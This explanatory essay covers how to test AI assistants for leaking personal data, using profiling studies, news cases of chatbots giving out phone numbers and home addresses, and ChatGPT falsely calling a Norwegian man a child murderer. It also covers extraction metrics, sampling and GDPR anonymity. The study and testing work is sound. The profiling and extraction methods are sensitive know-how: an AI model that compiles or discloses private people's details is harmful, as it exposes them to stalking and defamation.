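In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built profiles of two groups of 30 people, all of whom consented. For the first group, they randomly picked first authors from papers at a recent computer science conference and emailed them for permission. They chose academics because so much reliable information about them is online, which makes them close to a worst case. The second group were volunteers of varied ages and occupations.

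The researchers gave each system only an academic's full name and main affiliation. They tested ordinary chatbots, commercial "deep research" products that search for several minutes, and their own program, IcebergExplorer, which searches repeatedly, discards pages that seem to be about someone else, and uses what it has found to decide what to look for next. They chose academics as subjects, following earlier studies including *When LLMs Go Online* by Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), but looked for much more than basic identifiers such as names and email addresses.

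Two people checked every fact and link about the academics by hand, including about 8,000 facts for IcebergExplorer. They removed duplicates and counted a fact as correct only if it was true and clearly about the right person. Both checked the same 30 percent or so of the sample, and they agreed more than 95 percent of the time.

The table shows what percentage of the facts reported about the academics were correct. For DeepSeek, the column with reasoning shows a different model, R1, instead of V3.

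| Model | Search off | Search on | Search and reasoning | IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 71 | 92 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | not reported | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0 | 8 | 10 | 78 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 0 | 6 | 2 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 3 | 5 | not tested |

GPT-4o gave no correct facts with search off and about five per person with search on. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had not memorized information of this kind. The zero scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because Gemini and Doubao refused 70 percent of the requests with search off and Qwen refused 97 percent. With search on, the chatbots refused none. DeepSeek V3's results are better evidence, because it answered requests about all 30 people with search off, giving roughly three facts for each, all of them wrong. However, the researchers asked for a whole profile, and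 a model that fails at that might still answer a direct question about one fact.

"Search on" can refer to very different setups. Gemini was right 4 percent of the time with its own search and reasoning and 93 percent of the time inside IcebergExplorer. The model was the same, so most of the difference must come from how the system searched and what it gave the model to read. A result from a searching assistant therefore applies to the whole product, and it can change if the company replaces the search tool but keeps the same model.

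### Cost, speed and the human comparison

Chen and colleagues summarize their result as more than 90 percent accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but these figures come from different runs. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took an average of 21 minutes per academic. GPT-4o took about five minutes but refused to profile 30 percent of the academics. The $3 is also an upper limit, since at the prices the researchers quote, the 565,000 tokens in an average Gemini run would cost between $0.35 and $2.83, depending on how many were input and how many were output.

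Three doctoral students in computer science did the same task by hand. They took about 18 minutes per person and found an average of 15 facts, all correct. IcebergExplorer with Gemini took slightly longer but found 96, of which 93 percent were correct.

Part of that advantage may come from programs listing every award and publication, when a person who has understood someone's career might stop writing. The researchers counted facts in the smallest units they could verify, and the largest categories included professional accomplishments and online accounts. This method counts an old conference talk and a home address equally. The researchers separately asked 60 people how invasive various kinds of information would be. Participants rated conclusions pieced together from several sources as the most invasive, followed by facts implied by a single source, and then details that anyone could find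 by searching.

### Volunteers who checked their own profiles

The second group is closer to the general public. IcebergExplorer, running on GPT-4.1, profiled all 30 volunteers and found an average of 68 items per person in about six minutes. Each volunteer checked every item about themselves, and together they confirmed 92 percent. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent.

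With the same model, accuracy for the academics was only 79 percent. It would be surprising if ordinary people were easier to profile correctly than published researchers, and other differences may explain the gap. GPT-4.1's errors about the academics were concentrated in a few kinds of facts, including one that it got right just 21 percent of the time, and the volunteers' profiles may have contained fewer facts of those kinds. The people who checked the academics' profiles also needed evidence that a fact was true, while volunteers could approve a fact because they knew it was. However, only 70 percent of the links for volunteers were correct, compared with nearly 100 percent for academics, which suggests that the right pages for volunteers were harder for IcebergExplorer to find.

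Accuracy here means the share of reported facts that were true. It does not measure what share of the facts available online the program found, or how many it found about the least visible volunteer. The program collected about nine links per volunteer, of which perhaps six were correct. Vorrinaki has four pages, and a program that found all four might still report only a few facts. People who volunteer for a test like this may also have a larger online presence than others, and the average could be 68 even if one volunteer had almost nothing.

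Some of the answers were inferences from retrieved pages. For one volunteer, the program inferred a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income, none of which appeared in any single source. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked. A tester would miss such inferences by classifying every answer from a searching assistant as retrieval, or by looking for a page that stated the fact. Removing the pages can still help. Chen and colleagues helped volunteers send erasure requests to websites, which took down the original material and copies of it. In other incidents they describe, though, assistants continued to show details after someone had deleted the original post.

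### Phone numbers and home addresses in the news

Journalists have found cases outside planned studies. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* on chatbots that gave out people's real phone numbers. Her article covered work by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student, and two collaborators on how chatbots can be used to find personal information (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). In one case, Gemini returned a researcher's number from a page that was hard to find through ordinary search.

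That case is good evidence that an assistant can expose information that was public in theory but that hardly anyone would have found. Because the page exists, the assistant probably retrieved the number from it during a search, although the page could also have been in the training data. The case doesn't show how often this happens, because people whose numbers stay hidden have no reason to contact a journalist.

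A reporter who followed up on the article got an old address and phone number from ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026). The reporter could verify both, but journalists publish under their own names, so they are easier to find than most people.

In December 2025, reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, gave the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for ten of them and addresses that had once been correct for another seven, as Business Today (2025) reported.

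A stranger's street address is too hard to guess for luck to explain these results. The seven outdated addresses support this, because a model that was inventing answers would be unlikely to produce someone's former address. A test also needs to count outdated addresses separately from other wrong answers, since they could send a stalker to whoever lives there now.

Ten out of 33 is a weak estimate of the risk to the public. Even if the names were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent. The count also does not separate what the assistant found on the web from what the model remembered from training. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, connects the result with data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal records. If that is right, the rate would depend heavily on the country. Data brokers' records of Americans could make an American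 much easier to find than a dental assistant in Crete, whatever the AI's capabilities.

### A number without a name

The most puzzling case began in Spain in August 2026, when a woman angry about a late order messaged Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, on WhatsApp to demand a refund. She thought she was writing to an online pharmacy, and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash had given his number as the pharmacy's. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, reported that Fernando had received at least eight such messages and calls by October, including questions about a laser treatment, a used mountain bike and a delivery of mangoes. Where he could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but a Russian cook looking for work had got the number from ChatGPT.

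The screenshot is strong evidence that an assistant gave out Fernando's number, but how the assistant produced it is unknown. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a business. Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are retrieving numbers from pages that associate them with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number without a source, because they produce some sequences of digits more often than others. *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Google also told the newspaper the number might be invented, and that an ordinary search for it found nothing.

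Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which allows up to 200 million of them. If the assistants were inventing numbers evenly across this range, customers of several unrelated businesses would almost never reach the same man. The assistants are therefore not choosing evenly, but Hernández-Orallo's explanation does not require them to. An old web page also remains possible despite the empty search result, since search engines do not list everything.

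A tester could narrow down the possible sources of the number by switching search off and asking the assistant for the phone numbers of invented Spanish pharmacies. If it gave Fernando's number, it would not need a live web page to produce it. The model might have memorized the number from an old business directory, or it might tend to produce those digits. If the number appeared only for real businesses with search on, an overlooked web page would be a more likely source.

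None of the tests built around people's names would have found this problem. Fernando's callers got his number by asking Gemini about a pharmacy or a bicycle shop, so someone could ask about Fernando repeatedly without seeing it. To detect such cases, a tester would have to collect the phone numbers that assistants give for businesses and check whose they are.

### Switching search on and off

In a sound test, the tester asks an assistant the same questions about the same people with search off and with search on. In a hypothetical example, the tester asks where each of 200 volunteers works.

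| | Right with search on | Not right with search on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with search off | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Not right with search off | 72 | 104 | 176 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 12 to 45 percent with search. Search seems to have led to the correct answer for the 72 people in the lower left. For the six in the upper right, it made the answer worse, perhaps because the assistant opened a page about someone with the same name. The difference between the totals, 66 people, doesn't show how many people are in each group.

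Some of the 72 may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Running each condition several times would show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The tester also has to record refusals separately, because they fell sharply in Chen and colleagues' experiment when search was on. Finally, the tester needs to record whether the assistant used the search tool in each run, because it may not search even when it is allowed to.

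The next comparison is with a conventional search engine. Suppose a person with five minutes per volunteer finds the workplaces of 60 of the 72. The assistant then found the workplaces of only 12 people, or 6 percent of the sample, whom an ordinary search would have missed. For the other 60, it saved a few minutes each. That saving matters if someone wants to look up thousands of people, but revealing a detail that was practically hidden is a different harm. The searcher should start with the same information as the assistant and record how far down the results the answer appeared. This position is important in the *MIT Technology Review* case, where the page existed but ordinary search buried it.

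Researchers also need to record the date of each run, because companies change models and search tools, websites change their pages, and people move house. Futurism's result describes Grok in December 2025 and may not describe it now. Saving the assistant's answer and the pages it cites lets someone check later whether the assistant misread a page or the page itself was wrong. Publicity can spoil a test, because once a newspaper has written about a person's case, the assistant may find the article.

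Removing a document from the web can test whether a searching assistant relies on it, and takes less computation than training models with and without the document. If the assistant supplies Vorrinaki's birthplace, she can have the newspaper take its item down and repeat the question with search still on. If the answer disappears and nothing else has changed, the item was probably the source. If the answer persists, the assistant may be using a copy, the search engine may have stored the old text, or the model may have memorized the birthplace.

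### Pages planted on the web

An assistant can open a page without citing it, so its citations may not show everything it read. Testers can get more direct evidence by publishing pages on their own website. Each page describes an invented person and includes a random detail, such as a club membership number, that appears nowhere else. If the pages are published after the model's training has ended, an assistant that gives that detail correctly must have got it from the web. The website's server records every page request, so testers can compare that record with the assistant's answer.

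| Server recorded a request | Answer includes the number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The assistant fetched the page and used it |
| Yes | No | The assistant fetched the page but ignored the number or withheld it |
| No | Yes | The assistant used a copy stored by a search engine |
| No | No | The assistant did not find the page |

If each page has a different number, the tester can tell which page an answer came from. The tester can also measure how thoroughly an assistant reads by changing one feature at a time, such as putting the number in the main text of one page and in a reader's comment on another. This method puts no real person's details at risk.

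Search engines routinely visit pages to update their indexes, so a request in the server's record counts as evidence only if it arrives while the assistant is answering and similar requests do not arrive when nobody has asked anything. Some automated visitors do not identify the company that runs them. A new website with few links to it may also be missing from search results, in which case failing to find it is weak evidence about the assistant.

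An invented person with a unique name is easier to identify than most real people, who share their names with others and whose pages may contradict each other. Planting pages about several invented people with the same name would make the test harder and more realistic. The tester could then measure how often the assistant gives one person's number as another's, an error that a test with unique names cannot detect.

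## Counting refusals, false answers and rare leaks

A test of an assistant produces a pile of replies, and the tester has to turn them into a figure. Suppose a tester asks an assistant once where each of 100 private people works, and sorts the replies like this:

| Reply | People |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer | 40 |
| Names the current employer | 12 |
| Names a former employer | 6 |
| Names the employer of someone with the same name | 8 |
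| Names the right kind of workplace but the wrong one | 4 |
| Names an employer with no link to the person | 30 |

The assistant was right about 12 of the 100 people, which is 12 percent of the whole group and 20 percent of the 60 for whom it gave an answer. It made a false statement about the other 48, or 80 percent of those 60. Each percentage is accurate, but reported alone it can make the assistant look either discreet or dangerous. If the developer trained the assistant to decline in the 30 cases where it had invented an employer, its accuracy on the questions it answered would double to 40 percent, but it would still disclose the same 12 workplaces.

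### What a refusal shows

A refusal rate measures how often an assistant declines when someone asks in a particular way. A high rate on direct requests for private people's addresses suggests that a stranger who asks outright will usually get nothing, but the model may still have the addresses. In the RWKU benchmark, training a model to reply that it did not know the answer greatly lowered its score on direct questions, but lowered it much less on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people.

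A refusal may come from a filter rather than the model. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a chatbot as a system of several components, including filters that process the user's input and the model's output. A refusal rate measures the whole system. In 2024 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed a complaint asking OpenAI to correct a person's date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Such a block could raise the refusal rate for this person to 100 percent while leaving the wrong date in the model.

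A refusal is not evidence that the model contains the fact. If an assistant declines to discuss 70 of 100 real people and 70 of 100 invented ones, it is probably reacting to the kind of question. Finding out what the model contains requires a probability measurement like WikiMem's. Developers can make this measurement on their own models, and anyone can make it on a model whose weights are public.

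### Asking the same question a thousand times

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A fact that appears in one answer out of a thousand is easy to miss. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for such rare leaks. In a prefix continuation test, a training passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if the model has a chance of *p* or more of reproducing its ending at least once in *n* independent attempts.

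If a single answer leaks the fact with probability *q*, it fails to leak it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* answers all fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. So

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose a model gives Eleni Vorrinaki's phone number in 0.1 percent of its answers. The chance that 1,000 answers all omit it is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent. The chance of a leak is about 1 percent with ten answers, and it reaches 50 percent at 693 answers and 95 percent at 2,995.

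If 1,000 answers contain no leak, the formula lets the tester say with 95 percent confidence only that the leak rate is below about 0.3 percent, so the model could still leak the number once in every 400 answers.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate *q* without generating all those answers, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the true continuation, and then put it into the formula. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the two methods agreed. Testers of commercial chatbots usually have to collect the answers instead.

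Hayes and colleagues leave the choice of *n* and *p* to the tester, because a risk that is acceptable for a common phrase may be unacceptable for personal information. They suggest basing *n* on how many queries an attacker could make. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets a minimum *q* instead. The two approaches are interchangeable. For example, requiring an even chance of a leak within 1,000 attempts is the same as requiring a *q* of at least 0.07 percent.

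### One deterministic answer per person

Many tests remove the randomness by making the model choose its most probable token at every step. The model then always gives the same answer, so the test is repeatable and each question has to be asked only once. But the result can be badly misleading. Suppose a model would give Vorrinaki's birthplace as Athens 50 percent of the time and as Heraklion, the correct answer, 46 percent. The test would record "Athens" and score zero, though nearly half of the people who ask an ordinary chatbot would be told "Heraklion".

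With longer text, a single token can decide the result. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B's most probable token matched the training text 36 times in a row. The correct next token ranked second, so the deterministic continuation went wrong there and did not return to the training text. With random sampling, the model reproduced the full 50 tokens 16.2 percent of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

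Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3 percent of them in the deterministic test, but 9.04 percent could be extracted with enough random attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. Which model looked safer also depended on the test, as Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the deterministic test but less under repeated sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

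A deterministic test can also overstate what an occasional user would see. When the researchers required at least a 50 percent chance of extraction, Pythia 2.8B's extraction rate stayed below the deterministic rate of 1.3 percent until they allowed more than 17 attempts. The deterministic rate is therefore a poor estimate for both someone who asks once and someone who keeps asking.

With enough attempts, a model might produce the right text by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not been trained on. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3 percent of them had a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron passages. Spam may be harder to predict than office email, which would exaggerate the difference, but the difference is large.

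This reassurance applies to passages of 50 tokens, not to short facts. A model asked 1,000 times where Vorrinaki was born may name most of the sizeable towns in Greece, so "Heraklion appeared at least once" would be true of almost any Greek woman. If a fact is easy to guess, the tester should report how often the answer appears, alongside the baseline for similar names. A single appearance of the correct phone number is strong evidence, because 1,000 random guesses at eight unknown digits have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the right one.

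The danger of a rare leak depends partly on whether anyone can recognize it. Hayes and colleagues argue that a leak after several attempts can be as harmful as one on the first attempt, because people can verify phone numbers and credit card numbers by other means. A stranger can call each phone number on a list of candidates, but would find it much harder to tell which of 1,000 answers about someone's medical history is true.

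Pooling the answers can hide how many people are at risk. Suppose a tester asks a model for the phone numbers of 100 people, 1,000 times each, and 100 of the 100,000 answers are correct, a leak rate of 0.1 percent. If every person has the same risk, the model will have leaked about 63 people's numbers at least once. But all 100 correct answers could also be for one person, whose number the model gives one time in ten. A test should therefore report the number of people exposed as well as the number of leaks.

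### The false murder story

Most of these measures count only the true facts that a model reveals and treat everything else, including false answers, as no leak. But a false answer can be much worse for the person it describes than a true one.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models in Norway* (2025) quotes the reply. ChatGPT described him as a father convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and of trying to murder a third, and said the case had shocked the country. No such crime had happened, but The Decoder reported that the story gave his correct hometown and the correct number and sex of his children. Nobody outside OpenAI has established where those details came from.

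ChatGPT was right about Holmen's town, the number of his children and their sex, but it falsely accused him of murder. The correct details made the accusation more dangerous, because anyone who knew Holmen would recognize him. He told noyb that what scared him most was that someone could read the story and believe it. A test that averages the four claims would score this reply at 75 percent, so a tester needs to record serious false statements separately.

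noyb (2025) filed a complaint for Holmen with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. It argues that OpenAI broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model. Ireland's data protection authority has since taken the lead. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the last entry in its log was an update from the Irish authority on 30 June 2025.

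ChatGPT no longer produces the story, which noyb attributes to its ability to search the web, according to heise online. This protects Holmen in the current product, but it does not show that anyone corrected the model. A tester could check by asking many times with search off and applying the formula for rare leaks, which works equally well for rare accusations.

Holmen's is a single case, and it became known because the answer was so shocking, so it cannot show how often models accuse private people of crimes. To estimate a rate, a tester would have to ask about many people and read the answers, since no answer key can list every false thing a model might say. Asking about invented Norwegians would also help. If the model accused them of crimes as often as it accused Holmen, the accusation would have little to do with his name.

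### Answers that are partly right

Several kinds of wrong answer show that the model or its search tool had real information. The six former employers in the first table belong in a separate category for outdated facts, along with the old home addresses that Grok gave reporters. Training data may not show when a fact was true. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers record the date of scraped data and validate the data before training. The date would help a developer distinguish an outdated fact from one that was never true.

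A wrong-person answer attaches a false claim to one person and may disclose a true fact about another. Sometimes the two people are connected in real life. In a case that heise online describes, ChatGPT presented a longtime court reporter as a criminal, confusing him with the defendants in the cases he had covered. His name had presumably appeared beside those crimes in many articles. A scoring program that compared the answer with the reporter's biography would mark it wrong but would not detect that ChatGPT had confused him with the defendants.

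The tester needs to decide how to count partial matches before reading the answers. A date of birth with the right day and month but the wrong year has about a 1 in 365 chance of being luck alone if the model is guessing, so it is decent evidence of memory. If the tester also accepts the right month and year, or any date within a week, lucky matches become more common, and the baseline has to use the same rule.

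### When a model counts as anonymous

The choice of figure has legal consequences in Europe. The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. If a trained model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained when a model counts as anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

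The EDPB sets two conditions about people whose data went into training. The likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the time and money needed, the other information available to that person, and current technology. A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

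Several details of the opinion bear on how to count:

- The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". A low average is not enough if the model readily gives away one person's phone number.
- Direct extraction explicitly includes probabilistic extraction, so a single deterministic answer per person is weak evidence of anonymity.
- Inaccurate personal data counts too. A false answer is not automatically harmless under this test.
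- Filters and trained refusals may make it harder to obtain data through queries without reducing the risk for someone with direct access to the model. A high refusal rate therefore addresses only one of the two conditions.
- Passing a test of known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

The EDPB leaves authorities to decide case by case what probability is insignificant. It expects developers to document who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from this documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

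Five months earlier, the Hamburg DPA had concluded instead that language models do not store personal data. It noted that a model works with fragments of words. The invented name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns during training how likely such pieces are to follow one another. The DPA argued that neither the pieces nor the relationships between them refer to a particular person the way an IP address or a vehicle identification number does.

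Hamburg's argument about fragments is weak because cutting a phone number into pieces does not make it anonymous if the model reliably puts them back in order. The EDPB also holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Hamburg's second argument is better. European case law disregards means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and Hamburg considers extraction attacks too demanding for ordinary users, who would also need the training data to verify the results. This is persuasive for a passage so improbable that nobody could prompt the model often enough to see it, but less so for a phone number, which anyone can check by calling it. Holmen also needed no technical skill to get his own hometown out of ChatGPT.

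The disagreement affects what Vorrinaki could demand. Hamburg accepts that the GDPR covers a chatbot's output, so she could ask the company running it to stop giving out her birthplace, and a filter might be enough. But in Hamburg's view she would have no rights over the model itself. Under the EDPB's approach, a model that contains her data may fall under the GDPR even if a filter keeps the data out of every answer.

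The EU's legal definition of personal data had not changed by late 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus package, so that data would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that final negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament agreed on its own position.

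Regulators are still developing their interpretation of the existing definition of personal data, though. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). If authorities apply this approach to language models, a developer with the weights and training data might hold personal data while a customer with only a chat window does not.

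### Any phrasing or every phrasing

A tester who asks for the same fact in several ways can count it as leaked if any phrasing succeeds (WikiMem's lenient rule) or only if every phrasing does (its strict rule). Suppose a tester asks for Vorrinaki's phone number in ten ways, 100 times each. Nine phrasings never produce it, and each answer to the tenth has a 1 percent chance of containing it. The average leak rate is 0.1 percent, and the number does not count as leaked under the strict rule. But there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the answers contains it.

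The EDPB's test supports Staufer's argument that the "any" rule is closer to the law. A developer that calls its model anonymous is claiming that no means reasonably likely to be used will extract the data, so one ordinary question that extracts the data refutes the claim. Under the "every" rule, a developer could pass by finding one awkward wording to which the model never responds.

But "any" cannot mean every sentence that someone could type. The law firm VISCHER (2024) compares the prompt to a key to memorized data, and argues that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it depends on the application. "What is Eleni Vorrinaki's phone number?" is a likely prompt. The exact 50 words that preceded the number on a deleted web page are less likely from a neighbour, but not from a developer that kept a copy of the page. A tester should therefore choose the phrasings in advance, say who might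 plausibly use each, and use the same ones for the baseline.

The "every" rule is useful to someone asking for erasure. If a model gives the same unusual fact in response to ten differently worded questions, it probably links that fact strongly to the person's name, and the person can expect the authority to reproduce the result. If the fact is missing from some of the answers, that is only weak evidence that the model is anonymous. The most informative measure of anonymity is each person's leak rate under whichever likely phrasing produces the most leaks, with the most exposed people reported individually rather than averaged with everyone else.

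## How the choice of subjects decides what a test can show

A measurement of how readily a model gives out subjects' phone numbers applies to the general public only if the tester could have picked any member of the public and knows how likely each person was to be picked. Few tests come close to meeting these conditions, because most testers start from a list that was easy to get.

### Six places to find subjects

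| Source of subjects | Whom it covers | Whom it misses | Where the truth comes from | Consent | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | People notable enough for an entry | Nearly everyone | The entry | Testers rarely seek it, because the facts are already public | Notable people, and differences between models |
| Mentions in training text | Anyone the text names | People the text never names | The text | Hard to get from people known only as a string | How much personal detail a model repeats from that text |
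| Paid volunteers | Members of a recruitment site | People who are rarely online or who decline | The volunteer | Full | Those volunteers |
| Public registers | Everyone registered, with or without a web presence | Unregistered people | The register, for the few facts it holds | Possible, if the tester writes to people first | People on that register |
| Researchers' acquaintances | Friends and colleagues | Everyone else | The acquaintance | Full, though a friend may find it hard to say no | Whether a leak is possible at all |
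| Invented people | Nobody real | Everyone real | The tester's own invention | Not needed | The baseline, and how models treat unknown names |

A test that starts from training text usually samples details rather than people, so people whose details appear in many files are more likely to be included. Subramani and colleagues checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses by hand and found that Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly.

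Volunteers are closer to the general public, but they are still unusual. Staufer and Morehouse accepted only people who had completed at least 100 studies on the recruitment site with an approval rate of at least 99 percent, so their participants spend a lot of time online. The researchers call their 303 participants a non-representative convenience sample, with too many people from Poland and Portugal and perhaps too many who don't mind disclosing things about themselves.

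Registers are the best available source for people who never sought attention. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, started from the 9.1 million records in North Carolina's voter file, which gives each voter's age, address, party registration and self-reported race. They drew 19,998 voters to test how well programs infer race from names. The sample had equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters, unlike the state, so they reweighted some results to match the real population.

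A register can also end up in the training data. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) points out that North Carolina posts its voter file online, while Florida releases its file only on formal request and Lebanon's is not online at all. A model that knows a North Carolina voter's address may therefore have learned it from the same list the tester is using. That would be a real leak, but it would be weak evidence about what models reveal about people in places that keep their registers offline.

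Institutions hold records of ordinary people too. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) tests models trained on clinical notes by comparing patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. If a model produces a sensitive diagnosis equally often for both groups, it is probably inferring the diagnosis from details such as age and sex. The result applies to the patients in those records, most of whom are probably not famous.

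A list of professionals can miss most of the people a model talks about, even if it looks like a register. For *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) compiled 939 estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers from LinkedIn searches in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states, then asked four searching assistants to recommend such people. Only 26 of the 939 appeared in the 2,400 answers. The list accounted for 0.47 percent of the strings that looked like names, but many of those strings were not people. Its share of the strings that his program identified as individuals is a fairer measure, and was still very low at 6.8 percent.

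A test on the tester's own acquaintances can only disprove a claim that models never do something. If a model recites a friend's unlisted phone number, the claim that such models never leak private numbers is false, however the tester chose the friend. But if it recites none of twenty friends' numbers, the tester has learned very little about whether it would recite other people's.

Invented people provide a baseline for results on real people. Dasanaike created invented voters by pairing a real first and middle name with a real surname from the same racial group, which kept the full names plausible. Gemini inferred race correctly for 84.5 percent of the invented North Carolina names and 82.0 percent of the real ones. He acknowledges that some of the invented names may belong to real people elsewhere in the training data.

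### A million people, sampled two ways

How often a model leaks people's phone numbers depends on how many times those people appear in the training data.

| Mentions per person | People | Share who are exposed (%) | People exposed | Share of all mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 990,000 | 0.1 | 990 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 5 | 495 | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 77.1 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 1,575 | 100 |

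If a tester picks people at random, the model will expose 0.16 percent of them on average. If the tester instead picks random mentions in the training data and tests the person each one refers to, the figure for the same model will be about 70 percent, because more than three-quarters of the mentions refer to the same 100 people. Both figures are correct, but the 70 percent describes a typical mention and greatly overstates the risk to a typical person.

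People who are not famous are at risk too. Each person with two mentions has only a tiny risk of exposure, but there are so many of them that they account for 990 of the 1,575 exposed people, or 63 percent. Eleni Vorrinaki, with four mentions, is much closer to them than to the other groups.

A tester can study every group without distorting the total by sampling each group separately and then weighting the results. This is called stratified sampling. Each subject counts for as many people as he or she represents, which is one divided by the probability of selection:

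estimated number exposed = sum over groups of (leaks found × people in group / people sampled).

Suppose the tester chooses 4,000 people and gets exactly the expected number of leaks.

| Mentions per person | People sampled | Leaks found | People each subject represents | Estimated people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 3 | 330 | 990 |
| 100 | 900 | 45 | 11 | 495 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
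| All | 4,000 | 138 | | 1,575 |

The unweighted rate is 138 out of 4,000, or 3.5 percent, about 22 times too high. Weighting brings it back to 0.16 percent.

The total in the table is correct, but the estimate is fragile because most of it comes from three leaks, each of which stands for 330 people. The tester could easily have found one leak in that group, or five, and the estimate would have been 915 or 2,235. There was a 5 percent chance of finding none. For the overall rate, the stratified sample is hardly more precise than 4,000 people picked at random from the whole country. Its advantage is that it measures the smaller groups, since a simple random sample of that size would contain about 40 people with 100 mentions and probably nobody with 100,000.

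In principle, weighting could also correct the sample drawn by mention. Each draw would be weighted by one divided by the person's number of mentions. But only about 153 of 1,000 random mentions would lead to people with two mentions. In 86 percent of such samples, none of those people would be exposed, so the tester would have no leak to give extra weight to.

To group people roughly by how often they appear online, a tester can draw 50,000 names from a country's population register, count how often each appears in an open training dataset and group the names by count. The tester then picks subjects from every group. Inaccurate counts make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If a woman lands in the wrong group because someone else shares her name, her result still gets the right weight, which depends only on her chance of being picked from that group. The tester can therefore use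 counts from an open dataset even when testing a commercial model whose training data are secret.

Weighting a sample cannot correct for leaving out people who had no chance of being selected. A sample drawn from Wikipedia excludes everyone without an article, and one drawn from the training text excludes everyone the text never names. Adding a thousand more celebrities to a test would make its estimate for celebrities more precise, but it would not show what models reveal about ordinary people.

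### When a test finds no leaks

Suppose 303 people, chosen at random, test their phone numbers and the model gives out none. As with repeated answers from one model, the chance of this result at a true rate of *p* is

(1 − *p*)<sup>303</sup>.

If the model exposes one in every thousand people in a country, a test of 303 people has a 74 percent chance of finding no leaks. The highest true rate *p* that such a result still allows is the one at which finding no leaks would have only a 5 percent chance. For 303 people, that rate is 0.98 percent. Dividing three by the number of people tested gives approximately the same answer.

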